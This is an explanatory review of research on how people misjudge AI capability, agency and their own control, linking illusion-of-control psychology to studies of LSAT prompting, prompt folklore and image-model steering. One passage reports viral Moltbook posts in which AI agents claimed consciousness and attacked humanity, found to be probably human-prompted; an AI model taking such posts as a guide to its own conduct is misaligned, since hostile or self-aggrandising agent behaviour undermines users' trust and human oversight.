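# Overestimating AI capability and control: what illusion-of-control research and related experiments show

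## What people misjudge about AI, and what counts as overrating it

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) can overestimate or underestimate how well it works, how far they can steer it and what it does on its own. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied one such error, the "illusion of control", which is the belief that one's actions change an outcome more than they do. Most of that work used lotteries, dice and flashing lights. Experiments on how people judge AI are newer and also draw on research into placebos, persuasion and reliance on automatic systems.

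People who discuss "overestimating AI" tend to conflate a user's beliefs about three things: the user's own influence (how much their choices change the result), the system's competence (how good it is at the task) and the system's agency (how far the result is its own doing rather than the product of luck, a fixed script or a person behind the scenes). A user can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

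### One right answer, three possible mistakes

Suppose a student is preparing for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Before she pastes a practice question into a chatbot, she tells it in the settings to act as an instructor with a perfect score who rules out the wrong options one by one. The chatbot answers correctly, and she concludes that her instructions worked.

The student's instructions probably did nothing. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 LSAT questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model got 98.8% right with a bare request and 98.6% with instructions much like the student's. So she is wrong about her influence, though she may be right that the model is good at the LSAT and worked out the answer itself.

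She might instead use a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, which got 56.7% of the same questions right with the bare request, and know that the model, not her instructions, produced the answer. If she then takes one success as a sign that the model is reliable on the LSAT, her mistake is only about the model's competence.

She would be mistaken only about agency if the app just looked up each practice question in a stored answer key. She would be right that it answers practice questions correctly and that her instructions change nothing, but wrong that it reasons. Ku faced a similar problem, because the models might have seen the older questions in training. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on a 77-question test released after its training data ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

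People also make the agency mistake outside thought experiments. Early in 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their owners), made headlines with posts in which agents claimed consciousness, founded religions and attacked humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced the viral themes and found none that began with an agent whose posting times looked clearly autonomous. When owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the themes that humans had started became 2.5 to 7.2 times less common. Timing is indirect evidence, so human prompting is a likely but not certain explanation. Readers who took the posts for spontaneous behaviour were right that the models could write them but probably wrong about whose idea they were.

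### Actual control as a difference between two probabilities

Actual control has an exact measure, which psychologists call contingency and write as ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A person's control over an outcome is the probability of the outcome when the person acts, minus its probability when the person does not. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a pill and 200 imaginary patients.

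| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 80 | 20 |
| Did not take the pill | 80 | 20 |

Here ΔP = 80/100 − 80/100 = 0. The pill has no effect, but someone who looks only at the top row sees 80 successes. The student also looks only at the top row. For her instructions, ΔP is 0.986 − 0.988 = −0.002, which is effectively zero. Another setting does give her some control. When Ku switched off GPT-5's "thinking", the reasoning it generates before it answers, accuracy fell to 95.5%, so ΔP for that setting is about 0.03. Control has to be measured separately for each action and outcome, because one settings menu can include both effective and ineffective options.

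ΔP measures influence only if the two rows are alike in other respects. A user who rewrites the prompt only for hard questions will get a misleading comparison.

Most users never fill in the bottom row at all. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, did so for a piece of chatbot folklore, the idea that models do better if the user offers a tip or makes a threat. Five models answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each under every prompt. There was no meaningful overall gain. Yet scores on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. Some of that must be luck: for a question that a model gets right half the time, 25 runs on each side leave a standard error of about 14 points on the difference, and the study made thousands of such comparisons. A user who tries the trick once,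 on one question, can't tell a lucky swing from an effect. (One prompt, a story about a mother's cancer treatment, did raise one model's engineering score by nearly 10 points, so the answer isn't a flat zero everywhere.)

Perceived control is how much a person believes their actions change the outcome. An illusion of control is perceived control that exceeds actual control. Ellen Langer, the psychologist who named the illusion, defined it a little differently, as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. The difference matters for AI because users who overrate the machine's ability might expect too much success without overestimating their own influence.

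In debates about AI risk, "control" can have a broader meaning. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the student has plenty of control over getting right answers from GPT-5, even though her instructions contribute nothing. ΔP measures control in a narrower sense, but that is the sense that lets us check a belief about a setting.

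### Capability, agency and the size of an error

Capability is what a system can do on a stated task, under stated conditions, at a stated date. The date matters because systems improve. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 163 out of a possible 180 on the LSAT. GPT-5's result corresponds to a 180, so a student whose opinion of chatbots dates from 2023 will now underrate them.

A highly capable model is not necessarily easy to control. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) give two reasons a user may be disappointed. The best result the model can produce may fall short of the best conceivable one, and the user may be unable to get the model to produce its best. To isolate the second problem, they showed people a picture an image model had made and gave them five tries at getting the same model to reproduce it. The model had already made the picture, so capability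 could not be the obstacle. Judges still found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and they rated the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress.

Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the target picture. With the same number of tries, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that users had made between their first and best attempts. Roughly half of the users' progress therefore required only repeated tries, not steering. The image models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may be easier to steer. The study also measured what users achieved, not how much control they felt, so it doesn't show that users overestimated their control.

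Agency is harder to define. It means the capacity to pursue goals and bring about results, and it comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, break it into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Experimenters usually vary only part of it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses "more agency" to mean more autonomy and holds the other components fixed.

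Where a measured value exists, the signed error is the belief minus that value. Someone who thinks the small DeepSeek model gets 90% of LSAT questions right has a signed error of about +33 points and overrates it. Someone who thinks GPT-5 gets 80% right has an error of about −19 points and underrates it. Users are well calibrated when their stated beliefs match measured frequencies, so that answers they call 70% likely to be right turn out right 70% of the time. A well-calibrated user can still be unable to tell which particular answers are wrong.

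People's beliefs about a system are also distinct from how they act on them. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output. In the experiment reported in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant that was set up to make some mistakes. Participants who had received an explanation of the assistant's structure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Yet participants in both conditions reported a strong sense of control, so this feeling did not reflect the difference in behaviour. Overtrust may explain that difference, but accepting a suggestion is direct evidence only of reliance.

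### Does the illusion of control say anything about machines?

The classic illusion-of-control experiments ask people how much their own button presses or choices affected some event. An inflated answer is a mistake about the person, so it doesn't by itself count as overrating AI. That person may even underrate the AI. The student who credits her instructions presumably thinks GPT-5 would have done worse without them, when it would have done just as well.

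Whether the older findings apply to AI depends on why the illusion of control occurs. Clinical and social psychologists have typically explained it as a way to protect self-esteem. If they are right, there is little reason to expect the same error about a machine, because nobody's self-esteem depends on it. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* disputes that explanation. Matute and colleagues instead see the illusion as a special case of a general error, in which people mistake coincidence for cause and effect. In this case, the supposed cause is their own act.

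They tested this with pairs of participants. One member of each pair decided which fictitious patients would get a drug, and the other watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. The drug had no effect, but both groups developed a similar illusion that it worked. This is some evidence that people overrate outside causes, which can include AI tools, much as they overrate themselves. But the experiment used a drug rather than an AI, and believing that something helps is different from believing that it is clever.

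### Illusion of control by proxy

Illusion of control by proxy may bear more directly on AI. The psychologists Michael Wohl and Michael Enzle used this term for people handing a game of chance to someone they consider luckier or more capable. *We like to exploit the luck of others* (Jarrett, 2009) describes their three experiments, in which students met a researcher's accomplice posing as another participant. If the accomplice claimed to be lucky, students were far more likely to let them pick a scratch card or spin a roulette wheel on their behalf. In the last experiment, students also bet more money, which seems to be better evidence, since they might hand over the wheel out of politeness but would hardly raise their bet for that reason.

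The lucky-stranger effect could explain why people overrate AI, with an impressive machine in the stranger's place, but the effect itself is in doubt. In *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, Polak, Stasiuk and Chodzyńska (2023) noted that the original strangers made extravagant claims (one said that since touching a famous lucky coin they couldn't lose), so students may have gone along out of curiosity or politeness. Their own three experiments, with 249 Polish students, used more believable descriptions on a screen. Students could get lottery numbers from the person described or from a random number generator. In the third experiment, 35 students chose a lucky player and 39 chose the generator. When the person was described as competent, 36 chose the person and 38 chose the generator.

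Bad reputations did affect the students' choices. In the second experiment, 26 of 34 students preferred the generator to an incompetent and unscrupulous financial adviser, and 23 of 34 preferred it to an unlucky player, though neither person could have made the numbers worse. Polak and colleagues acknowledge that this could also have a simple explanation. People who are indifferent still have to pick something, and a stranger's bad record is enough reason to pick the other option.

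Wohl and Enzle's students, unlike Polak's, could also have played for themselves, so the later work is not a direct replication. Neither set of experiments used an AI system, and both used pure chance, where no stand-in can improve the odds. Expecting GPT-5 to do well on an LSAT question is not an illusion, because GPT-5 is good at LSAT questions. At most, the proxy studies suggest that people sometimes treat a stand-in's reputation as relevant when it can't be, and the evidence that people avoid bad stand-ins is stronger than the evidence that they seek good ones.

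### Raising a belief and making it false

To establish that people overrate AI, researchers have to show that something can raise people's beliefs about a system without changing the system, and that the raised beliefs are then higher than the truth.

Whether something raises a person's belief in an AI's ability and whether she overrates that ability are separate questions. Suppose a student guesses that her chatbot gets 80% of LSAT questions right. The company renames it "LSAT Expert", changes nothing else, and her guess rises to 90%. If the underlying model is GPT-5, her signed error (her guess minus the model's actual score) shrinks from about −19 points to −9, so she still underrates it but is more accurate than before. If it is the small DeepSeek model, her error grows from +23 to +33, so she overrates it even more.

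The two questions also call for different experiments. A researcher tests whether a belief can change by keeping the system fixed and randomly varying what people hear about it or how it looks. Testing whether the belief is false also requires knowing the true value. This requirement has mostly confined research on control to the laboratory because, as *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains, the experimenter has to know how much control people actually have and be able to adjust it. For capability, tests like Ku's can supply the true value, provided that people's judgments and the test concern the same task and the same model. Agency has no agreed scale, so claims that people overrate it are usually the hardest to check.

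A false belief can also be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020), 48 adults turned a hand in a circle, out of their own sight, while a dot circled on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they had none. They were more likely to make the false claims when the replayed movement happened to resemble their own. A model in which people respond only to such resemblances predicted the errors about as well as one that added a bias towards claiming control.

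## How experiments make people feel in control of chance events

Most experiments on illusory control use a button and a light, a simpler setup than Yon's moving dot. On each trial the participant either presses the button or leaves it alone, and the light comes on or stays off. After a few dozen trials the participant rates how much control they had. Because the experimenter programmed the light, they can compare this rating with ΔP.

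Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, replaced the light with a ping. Whenever a blue triangle appeared, participants had one second to press the space bar or not, and then the ping sounded or didn't. After 40 trials they rated their control on a slider from −100 (their presses prevented the ping) through 0 (no control) to 100 (total control). The chance of a ping was 75% in one condition and 25% in the other, whether or not people pressed. Pressing made no difference in either condition (ΔP = 0), so an accurate participant would choose 0 both times.

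People rate their control over a light higher when it comes on more often, even if they can't influence it. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro, 2013) traces this finding to Jenkins and Ward (1965) and Alloy and Abramson (1979). According to Msetfi and colleagues, Allan and Jenkins found the same effect, with ratings close to zero when the outcome was rare and too high when it was common. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect. People's ratings also follow fairly subtle differences in real control, which is measured by ΔP, the probability of the outcome when they act minus its probability when they don't.

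### Why frequent success and frequent action mislead

Here are three ways that 40 trials might go for someone with no control at all.

| | Press, light | Press, no light | No press, light | No press, no light | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 presses, 25% success | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 presses, 75% success | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 32 presses, 75% success | 24 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

When the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, the number of presses that coincide with a light triples from 5 to 15. The number of lights that come on without a press also triples, which should cancel the impression of control, but people tend to give those trials less weight.

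Pressing more often has a similar effect. With 32 presses there are 24 coincidences, though actual control is still 24/32 − 6/8 = 0, and only 8 trials without a press are left for comparison. Someone who presses every time will see about 30 coincidences and can't work out ΔP at all. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024), participants decided which of 40 fictitious patients would get a drug. In the first two experiments, 42 of 503 participants treated everyone or no one, so they had no comparison either.

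People who want an outcome tend to act often. *La Ilusión Causal* (Yarritu, 2012) describes a 1996 experiment in which Helena Matute told half the participants to produce an outcome they couldn't control. She told the rest to find out whether they controlled it, and said the best way was to respond about half the time. Those trying to produce the outcome responded more often and rated their control higher.

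The student with the LSAT chatbot is much like someone who presses every time, because her saved instructions apply to every question. If people judge chatbots as they judge lights, she should feel a good deal of control over GPT-5, because it is nearly always right, and less over the weaker DeepSeek model, even if her instructions are equally useless on both.

Whether a light came on is also easier to judge than most real outcomes. In *Are the symptoms really remitting?*, Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) showed people ambiguous outcomes and argue that how people interpret them can itself produce the illusion. Anyone who counts doubtful cases as successes raises the outcome density in their own tally.

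### From ratings to behaviour

People can give a high control rating on a slider without risking anything, so the rating might not mean much. In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would pay for control they didn't have. Their 78 Cambridge students guessed where the ace lay among 13 face-down cards. In some rounds they could pay 10 pence to rotate a winning segment onto the cards they favoured, although the computer had already fixed the number of wins. Students who paid more often also tended to give higher control ratings in a separate button-and-light task. Some may have paid because spinning was more fun, but the link suggests that the ratings are not just careless.

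In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) varied how often people succeeded at a task they couldn't control. Seventy adults tried to light a bulb by choosing between two buttons. The bulb lit on 30%, 50% or 70% of trials, depending on the person's group, whichever button they chose. People in the groups with higher success rates reported more control. Everyone then played for money and could quit at any time. The bulb now lit on 50% of trials for all groups, while the payment for each success shrank from 10 cents to 1 cent. The 30%, 50% and 70% groups lasted 148, 159 and 169 rounds on average, and people who had felt more in control lasted longer. The true differences may be larger, because the game stopped at 200 rounds and 48 of the 70 people reached that limit.

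Their second experiment is harder to interpret. Among the 99 men who took part, those who had seen the bulb light 75% of the time rated their control about 30 points higher (out of 100) than those who had seen it light 25% of the time. All of the men then competed for money against a fictitious opponent whose luck kept improving. The 75% group stayed in this losing contest about 18 rounds longer, but their control ratings did not account for the difference. Perhaps a run of good results makes people expect more good results, whether or not they feel responsible for them.

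The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns financial traders. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson, Soane and Willman (2003) gave traders in the City of London a computer task that they couldn't influence. Those who felt more in control of it tended to perform worse at their jobs. This correlation can't show that the illusion cost them money, but it fits poorly with the idea that feeling in control is generally good for people.

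### Early wins and improving results

The order of successes may matter as well as their number, though researchers have disagreed about which order produces the stronger illusion of control. In 1975 Ellen Langer and Jane Roth had people make 30 predictions about chance events. Those who were mostly right early on had a higher opinion of their predicting ability than those whose successes came late. Ejova and colleagues count four studies in which early successes produced the stronger illusion and one, by Matute in 1995, in which late successes did.

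They also point out a weakness in Langer and Roth's evidence. Participants were asked how many predictions they got right, how many they would get right in future and how good they were at predicting. Someone could answer all three questions without believing that they influenced anything, and the first question is partly a memory test.

Ejova and colleagues asked about control and memory separately in an experiment where 334 adults bet on free kicks in a soccer game modelled on a slot machine. Everyone won 8 of 48 rounds, but depending on the group, the wins came mostly early, mostly late, at both ends or evenly spread. People with late wins were more inclined than people with early wins to credit their skill, practice and strategy. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many wins they remembered, and if anything the early winners remembered more. The effect on perceived control was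 small, as the order of wins explained about 3% of the variation.

Matute suggests that improving results feel like learning. Another possibility is that declining results make it obvious that a strategy isn't working. Either way, the effect should be relevant to people who rewrite a prompt until a model gives them what they want. They stop when they succeed, so the sequence always ends well, even when repeated tries alone would have been enough, as was the case for about half of the improvement that Vafa and colleagues measured.

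### Four explanations

Langer thought that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features of one, such as a choice to make or an object to handle. Tobias-Webb and colleagues cite a field study in which craps players bet more when they were throwing the dice themselves. Langer's lottery experiments seemed to show that choosing a ticket has a similar effect, but *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) concludes that choice doesn't seem to cause the illusion. Features of skill games can't explain the outcome density effect, because the button and the instructions are the same whether the light comes on 25% or 75% of the time.

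Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed in 1998 that people judge their control over an outcome using a shortcut, the "control heuristic". People consider whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and their actions. Frequent success provides more apparent connections, so this account does predict higher ratings of control at a 75% success rate. It also requires personal involvement, because people who do nothing have no action to connect with the outcome.

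The self-esteem explanation comes largely from depression research. Alloy and Abramson found that mildly depressed people did not show the outcome density effect, a result called "depressive realism". Some psychologists inferred that everyone else overrates their control to feel good about themselves. But Matute and colleagues argue that depressed people are more passive, so they press less often and see fewer coincidences between pressing and the outcome. In experiments that recorded how often people acted, this accounted for at least part of the difference. Researchers therefore can't use depressive realism to judge whether self-esteem is involved unless they also know how often each group pressed.

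The remaining explanation is associative learning, in which the illusion is a by-product of how people and other animals learn what goes with what. Matute and colleagues simulated it with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of such learning:

change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what was predicted)

"What happened" is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is the strength of the context (everything in the situation except the action), plus the strength of the action if the person acts. In the simulation, the learning rates work out to 0.24 for the action and 0.08 for the context.

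Suppose the first trial is a press followed by a light. The learner predicted nothing, so the error is 1, and the strengths rise from zero to 0.24 for the press and 0.08 for the context. The learner now predicts 0.32. If the second trial goes the same way, the error is 0.68 and the strengths rise to about 0.40 and 0.13. After two coincidences, the press has about three times the strength of the context.

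When the light comes on without a press, only the association between the context and the light gets stronger. Once the context predicts the light well enough by itself, the false association between the press and the light weakens towards zero. A learner who presses nearly all the time rarely sees the light come on without a press, so this correction rarely happens. In the simulation, the false association faded most slowly when both the action and the outcome were common, the same conditions that mislead people most.

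An algorithm has no self-esteem to protect, so the error evidently doesn't require that motive, but people may make it for a different reason. The simulated illusion disappears after enough trials, whereas people's illusions can persist. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, ordinary internet users rated a useless drug's effectiveness at 57 out of 100 after deciding whether to treat each of 100 patients.

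### Watching someone else act

These explanations make different predictions about bystanders. According to CORDIS's *The illusion of control*, if people overrate their control to protect their self-esteem, only those trying to produce the outcome should develop the illusion, whereas if the illusion comes from coincidences, people who merely watch should develop it too.

In 1985 Alloy and colleagues seemed to settle the debate in favour of the self-esteem explanation. People who acted overrated their control, while people who watched an external signal did not overrate how well it predicted the outcome. Yarritu points out that the groups answered different questions, one about control and the other about prediction. Yarritu also notes that Alloy and colleagues didn't report how often the active participants acted or how often the signal appeared, so the active group may have seen more coincidences.

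Yarritu, Matute and Miguel Vadillo removed both problems in the experiments behind Matute's finding that people form similar illusions about a useless drug whether they make the decisions or only watch. They used a yoked design, which pairs each observer with one active participant. In the first experiment, 46 people made the decisions for 100 fictitious patients, and 46 others each saw their partner's record. Everyone then answered the same question about how effective the drug was. The chance of recovery was 80% with or without it.

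The two groups' ratings did not differ detectably (p = .83). The share of patients who got the drug did predict the ratings, explaining 23% of the variation. But active participants had been told to find out whether the drug worked, not to cure people, so perhaps they had little pride at stake.

In the second experiment, participants arrived in pairs. The active member tried to cure as many patients as possible while the other watched on a duplicate screen in the next cubicle. Some pairs had seven doses for every ten patients and others had three. Active participants felt more involved than observers (67 out of 100, against 46), but again they did not rate the drug reliably higher. Pairs with more doses rated it reliably higher than pairs with fewer, and this was true of both active participants and observers.

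This is good evidence that people can develop the illusion without acting, which counts against any explanation that treats involvement as essential. It doesn't show that involvement has no effect, because an experiment with 46 people in each group has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also judged a drug, which may affect their self-esteem less than judging their own control would. Wanting to succeed could still matter indirectly, by making people act more often.

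Coincidences don't fully explain the illusion of control either. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, gamblers in rehabilitation rated the useless drug at 71, against 57 for the comparison group. The two groups had treated similar shares of their patients (63% and 60%), so the gamblers apparently drew a stronger conclusion from much the same evidence. Yon and colleagues found similar differences among healthy adults. Those whose judgments depended most on chance resemblances between their own movement and the dot's also had the strongest illusions of control.

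The observers may be the most instructive group for AI. Someone who reads a string of posts about a prompt that "works" has seen cases where other people used the prompt and the model succeeded, but usually hasn't seen how often the model succeeds without it.

### What reduces the illusion

If too many coincidences and too few comparisons cause the illusion, it should weaken when people act less often. The pairs with only three doses per ten patients did give lower ratings, although they still thought the drug worked. Drawbacks can also weaken the illusion by making people act less. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which a useless drug always caused side effects for one group's patients and never for the other's. Participants gave the harmless version more often and believed in it more. By that logic, a free and effortless habit, like adding a line to every prompt, is among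 the hardest to recognize as useless.

Knowing beforehand how often an outcome occurs anyway also helps reduce the illusion. Chow and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had learned to expect frequent recoveries showed a weaker illusion when they later judged a useless treatment. Because such training takes time, they tested a quicker method, explaining why scientists use control groups.

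In the first experiment, some participants read a one-page explanation that a drug works only if patients who get it recover more often than patients who don't. In the second, some participants also judged three claims by fictitious drug companies and received feedback on their answers. All participants then decided whether to treat each of 40 patients, one at a time, and rated the drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (cures it).

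Across both experiments, the explanation lowered ratings by about 7 points. Roughly half of that drop seems to have come from people giving the drug less often and so seeing more untreated patients. The estimate for the other half was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Chow and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, with 382 students, in which the computer decided who got the drug. The single-page version made no detectable difference. The version with practice claims helped slightly when recovery was common, but the evidence was weak.

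The explanation worked better when people didn't have to keep count. In the fourth experiment, 386 participants chose how many of the 40 patients to treat and then saw all the results on one screen. The single page lowered ratings by about 8 points and the practice claims by about 11, even though people treated about the same number of patients as before. It seems that people can make the right comparison if they know to look for it and have the four numbers in front of them, but struggle to assemble those numbers from memory.

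None of this removed the illusion when success was common. In all four experiments, participants whose patients recovered 80% of the time still rated the drug above zero on average, even after practising on the drug companies' claims.

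## Whether choosing creates an illusion of control, and whether people also underrate control

When people have no control over a light, they overrate their control most if it comes on often. Ellen Langer's best-known experiment, from 1975, tested the effect of choosing a lottery ticket, without any such run of successes. She sold $1 tickets, each with a picture of a football player, to 53 office workers, with the whole $53 going to one winner. Of these workers, 27 picked their own ticket and the other 26 received tickets matched to those picks (Clark and Wohl, 2021, *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*). Just before the draw, Langer asked how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

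Langer concluded that choosing made people feel more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, compare this to buying tomatoes. A shopper who picks her own can get better ones than the vendor would hand her, and people may choose a lottery ticket as if they could pick a better one too.

Many later experiments seemed to support the illusion of control. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (Stefan and David, 2013) pooled experiments on the factors thought to produce it and found a mean effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% interval 0.49 to 0.75), which means the average person exposed to such a factor scores higher than about 73% of people who aren't. But this average covers several factors besides choice, and the experiments used such different measures that Stefan and David suspect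 some captured different phenomena. The average is also too high if null results were less likely to be published.

### What an asking price measures

A ticket with a 1 in 53 chance of winning $53 is worth about $1. If the choosers' asking price reflected only their beliefs about the odds, they thought they had a 16% chance of winning, or about 1 in 6. Even the people who hadn't chosen would have thought their chances were twice what they were. It's hard to believe that so many office workers got the odds that wrong. They may have asked for more because they liked the player on the ticket, or because they couldn't easily buy another one.

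Bar-Hillel and Neter tested whether people who hold on to a lottery ticket expect it to win. They gave tickets to 61 engineering students in Haifa and offered each a chocolate truffle to swap tickets with a classmate. Although the students hadn't chosen their tickets, 36 refused to swap. Of those, only 5 thought their own ticket was more likely to win, while 4 thought it was less likely and 27 thought all tickets had the same chance. In a similar test with pens, over 90% of students agreed to swap.

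Bar-Hillel and Neter's preferred explanation is that people expect to feel more regret if they lose after a swap than if they lose with their original ticket. Their evidence is mixed. They varied whether students would find out that a ticket they had given up had won, and the number of swaps didn't follow the predicted pattern. They suggest that people dread having made the swap at all, whatever they learn afterwards. In any case, people can refuse to part with a ticket without overrating its chances, so Langer's prices are weak evidence about perceived control.

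Clark and Wohl note that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's results with coin tosses and dice. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, highlights four experiments published by Kühberger and colleagues in 1995 that also failed to replicate the effect of choice.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

The largest test so far is *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, in which Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons report 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. They write that they initially expected the effect to be robust.

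In the first experiment, 794 people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of theirs. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who picked rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and those who didn't at 5.45. It made no difference whether people got their numbers before the draw or between the draw and the reveal. The 95% interval for the effect of choice ran from −0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations, far below the meta-analysis's 0.62.

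Later experiments gave participants 50 cents and let them bet any part of it on their number, colour or combination. Choosing didn't reliably raise bets or confidence, even when the odds were hard to calculate or unstated. It also didn't make people more satisfied with chocolates that looked identical. When a separate group of 152 people could either pick a chocolate themselves or have one selected at random, 69% preferred the random selection.

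Results like these could also mean that the questions and bets were too crude to detect anything. The tenth experiment tested this by giving some participants real control. For half of the participants, every number from one to six had a 35% chance of winning. For the rest, the chances rose from 10% for number one to 60% for number six, so anyone allowed to choose could pick a better number.

| Lottery | Average bet by choosers | Average bet by non-choosers |
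|---|---|---|
| Die, every number equally likely | 21 cents | 21 cents |
| Roulette wheel, every colour equally likely | 12 cents | 11 cents |
| Six numbers, each with a 35% chance | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Six numbers, with chances from 10% to 60% | 25 cents | 20 cents |

Only the last difference was statistically reliable. In an experiment with chocolates, choosing also raised expected satisfaction by 1.8 points out of 9 when the flavours were labelled, but had no reliable effect when they weren't. The measures can therefore detect real control, at least when it is fairly large.

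### Beliefs that come before the choice

A difference did appear in the next four experiments, when people had to give exact probabilities. One of several identical boxes contained a $1 bonus, and participants estimated the chance that it was in theirs. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who had chosen their box and 32.1% among people who hadn't. With two boxes the averages were 50.9% and 49.0%, and with four they were 28.1% and 25.7%. Most participants, between 76% and 85% depending on the experiment, gave exactly the probability that chance would predict.

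This looks like a small illusion caused by choosing, but it can arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20% of people believe from the start that the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate is

0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%

If the computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the believers get the middle one. Their average estimate is (50% + 25% + 25%)/3, or 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. People who choose a box and people who are assigned one hold identical beliefs about the boxes, but their average estimates for their own box differ by 3.4 points, about the same as in the three-box experiment.

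To tell the two explanations apart, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the box each person considered most likely to win, whether or not it was their own. The estimate for this favourite should be higher after a choice if choosing creates a belief, but the same if people choose what they already favour. In the last two experiments, some participants gave estimates before getting a box, some after choosing one and some after the computer had given them one. The favourite's estimate was no higher after a choice than in either of the other groups. In the first of these experiments, 33% of the people asked beforehand already gave uneven estimates, although they had been told that all boxes had an equal chance.

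A weakness of this design is that the difference to be explained, in people's estimates for their own box, shrank to 1.0 and 0.4 points in these two experiments and was no longer statistically reliable. But the four earlier experiments, where the difference did appear, had also asked many participants about every box, and there too choosers did not rate their favourite higher than non-choosers did.

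In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people from a different recruitment platform. Uneven estimates were given by 20.7% of people asked beforehand, 22.2% of those who received a box at random and 22.0% of those who chose. The hypothesis that choosing made no difference predicted the data 50 times better than the alternative in the comparison between choosers and people given a box, and 22 times better in the comparison between choosers and people asked beforehand (these ratios are Bayes factors). The first comparison is still compatible with choosing raising or lowering the odds of an uneven estimate by up to about a fifth.

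Superstition was a much better predictor of uneven estimates. People who agreed, for example, that palm lines affect the future or that 13 is unlucky were more likely to give them, as were gamblers who reported more gambling problems. These are correlations, but they suggest where the uneven beliefs might come from.

Clark and Wohl question whether such experiments, which they call trivial guessing tasks, fairly test Langer's idea. Lottery players often choose family birthdays because those numbers already seem special. Here too, a belief guides the choice, and Clark and Wohl say their own view, that choice can amplify an almost magical belief about the game, is close to Langer's. But if people hold the belief before they choose, taking away the choice won't remove it.

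Comparisons between AI users have the same problem. If people who picked their own chatbot rate it higher than people whose employer picked it, choosing may have had no effect on their opinion. They may have picked the one they already thought was better.

### Which forms of the illusion are left

These results count against the claim that merely choosing among identical options makes people feel more likely to succeed. They don't affect the finding that people overrate their control when outcomes are frequent, because those experiments don't depend on a choice between options. They also don't contradict Yon and colleagues, whose participants claimed control of a dot when its movements happened to resemble their own, because a single draw from three boxes gives people no chance to notice such a coincidence.

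Early success may also create an illusion of control. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered replication of Langer and Roth's 1975 study, again found that people who won early thought they were better at predicting coin tosses. The effects were smaller than in the original study and again concerned predicting the tosses, not influencing them.

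Langer also named competition, familiarity and involvement as causes of the illusion. In her sixth study, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for ones in another lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The first group was also more confident of winning, so regret may not be the whole explanation. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that their brief task didn't test competition, familiarity or involvement.

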